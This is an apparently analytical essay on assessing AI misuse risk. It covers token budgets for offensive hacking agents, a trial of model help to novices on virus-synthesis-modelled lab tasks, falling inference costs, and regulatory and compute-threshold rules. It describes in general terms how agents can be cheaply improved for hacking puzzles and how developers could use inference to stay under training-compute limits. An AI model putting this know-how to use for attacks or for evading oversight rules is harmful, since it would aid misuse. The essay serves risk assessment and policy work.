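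If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the token budget, it passes 20% at about 14 million tokens. AISI paid an average of about $10 for runs of up to 50 million tokens, so a run of 14 million would cost about $3 if cost is proportional to tokens. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

Almost anyone can afford $10, so the 5% and 30% figures should not be read as the rates for poor and rich attackers. Attackers differ more in skill and in the kind of target they face. AISI's agent had a scaffold suited to long runs, which a person typing questions into a chat window lacks. If the 30% rate applied to a target and the runs were independent, an attacker who could reset the target and try again would have a 96% chance of at least one success in nine runs, at a cost of about $90. At the same rate, an attacker who is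 locked out after one failure would have a 30% chance, even with money for more runs.

Attackers can also spend money improving an agent before they use it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, by more than 40% relative to its baseline. They limited themselves to eight hours on one H100 graphics processor, which costs under $36.

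The puzzles come from a competition for high-school students, so the result is evidence of how cheaply an agent can be improved, but not much evidence about serious attacks. It still matters for setting thresholds, because a relative gain of 40% would raise a score of 15% to 21%, past the developer's 20% limit, for very little money. A developer that tests only its own version of an agent needs a margin at least large enough to cover such a gain.

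### Novices in a laboratory

Tests of agents working alone can't show how much a model helps a person who has to do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence.

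Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might otherwise have blocked some requests. Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

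The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the success rate that occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%.

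Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI, though anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

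With a single endpoint, someone who gave up on the first day also counts the same as someone who failed at the last step. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Partial progress matters for risk because someone attempting real misuse may have more than eight weeks. A person who has reached the second-last step by then might finish with a few more months, though we can't tell from the trial how often that would happen.

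These results describe one kind of actor, a novice working alone for 156 hours with a laboratory and materials provided. The trial was easier than real life, where a novice would have to find the laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. But people with some training may get more from a model because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results as a worst-case estimate.

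### Whether high-budget tests exaggerate the danger

One objection to testing models at very large budgets is that ordinary misusers will never use them that way, and the laboratory trial supports this. The heaviest user in the AI group used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about 3% of what AISI allows for a single attempt at a hacking task. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded a photograph, although one of a dish of cells can reveal problems that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

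Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overestimate how much models help novices, partly because experts write the questions. A model that outscores specialists on such questions may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. If an assessor used the model's score at 50 million tokens for the novice row of a risk table, that row's estimate would be much too high.

More tokens alone might not have helped these novices. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, although the interval included almost three times the odds of success. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and more training might have changed how they used it.

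The objection is weaker for software than for laboratory work. A skilled person can build a good scaffold once and publish it, and a beginner can then run it without understanding it. The beginner then scores close to the skilled person on any task that the agent can do alone. Laboratory work also requires steady hands and an eye for unhealthy cells, which a beginner can't get from a download. Relatedly, Hong and colleagues say that their results may not hold once others build easier interfaces or automated laboratory tools on top of the models.

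A test at the maximum budget exaggerates the risk only if the assessor applies its result to people who couldn't reproduce it. The simplest way to avoid this is to report how the success rate changes with budget and skill, and to use the rate that matches each group's resources and ability. AISI already uses elicitation experiments to model particular kinds of attacker.

### How long an assessment stays valid

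A group's budget buys more each year, so a risk estimate that is right when a model is released can be wrong a year later. How soon it becomes wrong depends on how fast prices fall, and the published rates differ widely because researchers measure different things.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, for the models that offered the best performance for their price. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also gives a yearly factor of very roughly 5 to 10.

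*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later Epoch AI report, estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking example. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price in this example fell roughly 80-fold a year, much faster than the average.

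Some estimates are much higher than 13-fold. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the cost of running a broad index of AI performance fell by a median of 73-fold a year. The paper also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The 73-fold estimate depends heavily on how the data are averaged and which score levels are included. A weighted average gives 32,000-fold, or 27-fold after removing one score level where a single expensive early model distorts the trend.

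*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) seems to contradict all of these. Zhu's index of the price per token, adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen at all, because every interval included both a rise and a fall. The November 2026 version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result.

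Zhu's and Epoch AI's findings conflict less than they appear to. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The per-task data also cover just 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, so they can't test Epoch AI's claim. The per-token index tracks prices across the whole market, whereas Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score. Epoch AI's measure is more relevant to misuse because an attacker can choose the cheapest model, provided that model doesn't refuse the attacker's requests.

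Suppose that a dangerous task costs $10,000 in model use today and that prices fall tenfold a year. It will cost $1,000 in a year, $100 in two years and $10 in three. More generally, if a task costs *C* and the price falls by a factor *f* each year, a group with a budget of *B* can afford it after

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}$$

years. For a group that can spend $500, the different estimates give very different dates:

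| Source of the rate | Yearly fall | Cost after one year | Time until the task costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu (price per token) | 1.7-fold | $6,000 | almost 6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | $2,000 | 22 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | $1,000 | 16 months |
| Roodman | 13-fold | $770 | 14 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA scores | 31-fold | $320 | 10 months |
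| Ruiloba Portilla | 73-fold | $140 | 8 months |

For a newly dangerous ability, the faster rates may be the better guide. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch AI found that the cost of matching a record score falls by about 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Developers carry out most risk assessments when a model is new, just before the price of its best abilities falls fastest.

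These rates apply to an ability, not to any particular model. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year, and that nearly all the improvement came from new models. A developer's judgement that its own closed model is too expensive for most misusers could therefore hold for years. But a judgement that the ability is too expensive for them from any model might fail within months, if a competitor releases a cheaper one. A government planning its defences needs this second judgement, as does a developer that defends a release by arguing that the ability is out of most people's reach.

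Falling AI prices also matter less when AI is a small part of a project's cost. If a project needs $10,000 of model use and $50,000 of equipment, a tenfold fall in the price of AI lowers the total from $60,000 to $51,000. Hacking requires little equipment, so the same fall can cut a much larger share of the total cost.

People with small budgets may also fall further behind well-funded ones if the newest abilities keep getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but a much smaller share in software repair and competition mathematics. Redwood Research capped agents' spending at between a quarter and a thirty-second of the cost of human work, and found that the length of tasks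 they could complete grew just as fast. A small budget therefore seems to delay access to new abilities in software tasks, including many hacking tasks, without slowing the rate at which they arrive.

### What regulators and developers require

The European Union has the clearest requirement to match tests to attackers. Developers of the most advanced models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include changing the inference compute, scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning the model.

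This is much better than only requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities, because a developer has to think about who the potential misusers are. But developers can still disagree about what those people can do. One developer could assume that they will use a chat window for an hour, and another that they will run an agent with 50 million tokens. Both could claim to have matched the abilities of potential misusers, but in AISI's illustration the first would report a score close to 5% and the second 30%.

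Developers' own policies are often vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standard, the others' standards could fall too. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

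The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs. Stelling and colleagues also scored companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do and have changed since. The vagueness still has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, but it can't fine a developer for violating a token budget that the policy never stated.

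A developer could make a commitment that outsiders can check, such as "We will give the agent 50 million tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task, and add safeguards if it solves more than 20% of the expert tasks." The commitment would also specify the type of attacker, for example a criminal group with $10,000 and three months. The developer could still choose the wrong numbers, but critics could see them and object.

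System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes give part of this information. The Future of Life Institute found that developers had reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, and success within five attempts in some tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Five attempts reasonably represent a user who gives up quickly. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a tester who makes five has a 23% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who can make a hundred is almost certain to get one. A "flexible" limit is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens the agent could have used.

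### Limits on training compute

Some rules are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which avoids the question of budgets. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much stricter limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

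Limits on training compute are appealing because compute is easier to measure than danger. A government can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run, before anyone has tested the model. The approach depends on training compute being closely related to what the finished model can do.

Ruiloba Portilla recounts Ord's argument that inference compute could break this connection. If extra inference is a cheaper way to gain ability than extra training, a developer can keep its training run below the limit and spend the savings on inference. In the extreme case, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

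Ruiloba Portilla tested this idea during a fellowship with MIRI's team, using public results on four benchmarks. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores levelled off as token use grew. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla reports it as 1.4.

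In this exchange, computation increases less than the number of tokens, because a smaller model needs less computation for each token. If a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about a third as much computation per token. The 14-fold increase in tokens is then a four- to five-fold increase in computation.

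Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ would take three such steps, or about 3,000 times as many tokens, if the exchange rate stayed the same. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that it would, because performance levelled off long before that. The data support this for exam questions, which make up most of the benchmarks, but AISI found that performance on its short hacking tasks had not levelled off at 50 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated attempts, which are especially useful to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. Ord's argument is therefore weaker for science questions than for hacking.

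The benefit of extra inference also depends on how hard the task is. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from extra inference as the smaller one. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more. The comparison covers only two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. If the pattern holds generally, then on the hardest tasks extra inference will be a poor substitute for more training, which would favour MIRI's approach.

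Ord also argues that developers could use inference to improve a model before its release. A developer could let a model reason at great length to produce excellent answers, train a model of similar size to give those answers directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program, improved in a similar way. Every training run could stay below a legal limit on computation, and the computation used to produce the answers would not count towards that limit unless the rules included it.

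Ruiloba Portilla takes more seriously the possibility that developers are running the loop Ord describes, though the evidence is circumstantial. Falling inference costs make the answers cheaper to produce, and developers increasingly train smaller models on more data, which makes each model cheaper to run. But they could be training smaller models just to serve customers at lower cost, and public data don't show whether any developer is running the loop.

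Ruiloba Portilla concludes that limits on training compute are still useful but need adjusting as inference improves. The exchange rate of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of tokens per order of magnitude of training compute gives a rough idea of the size of the adjustment. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the tokens people can afford is worth a five- to sevenfold increase in training compute, until scores level off. A government that wanted to hold abilities constant would have to lower its limit by the same factor.
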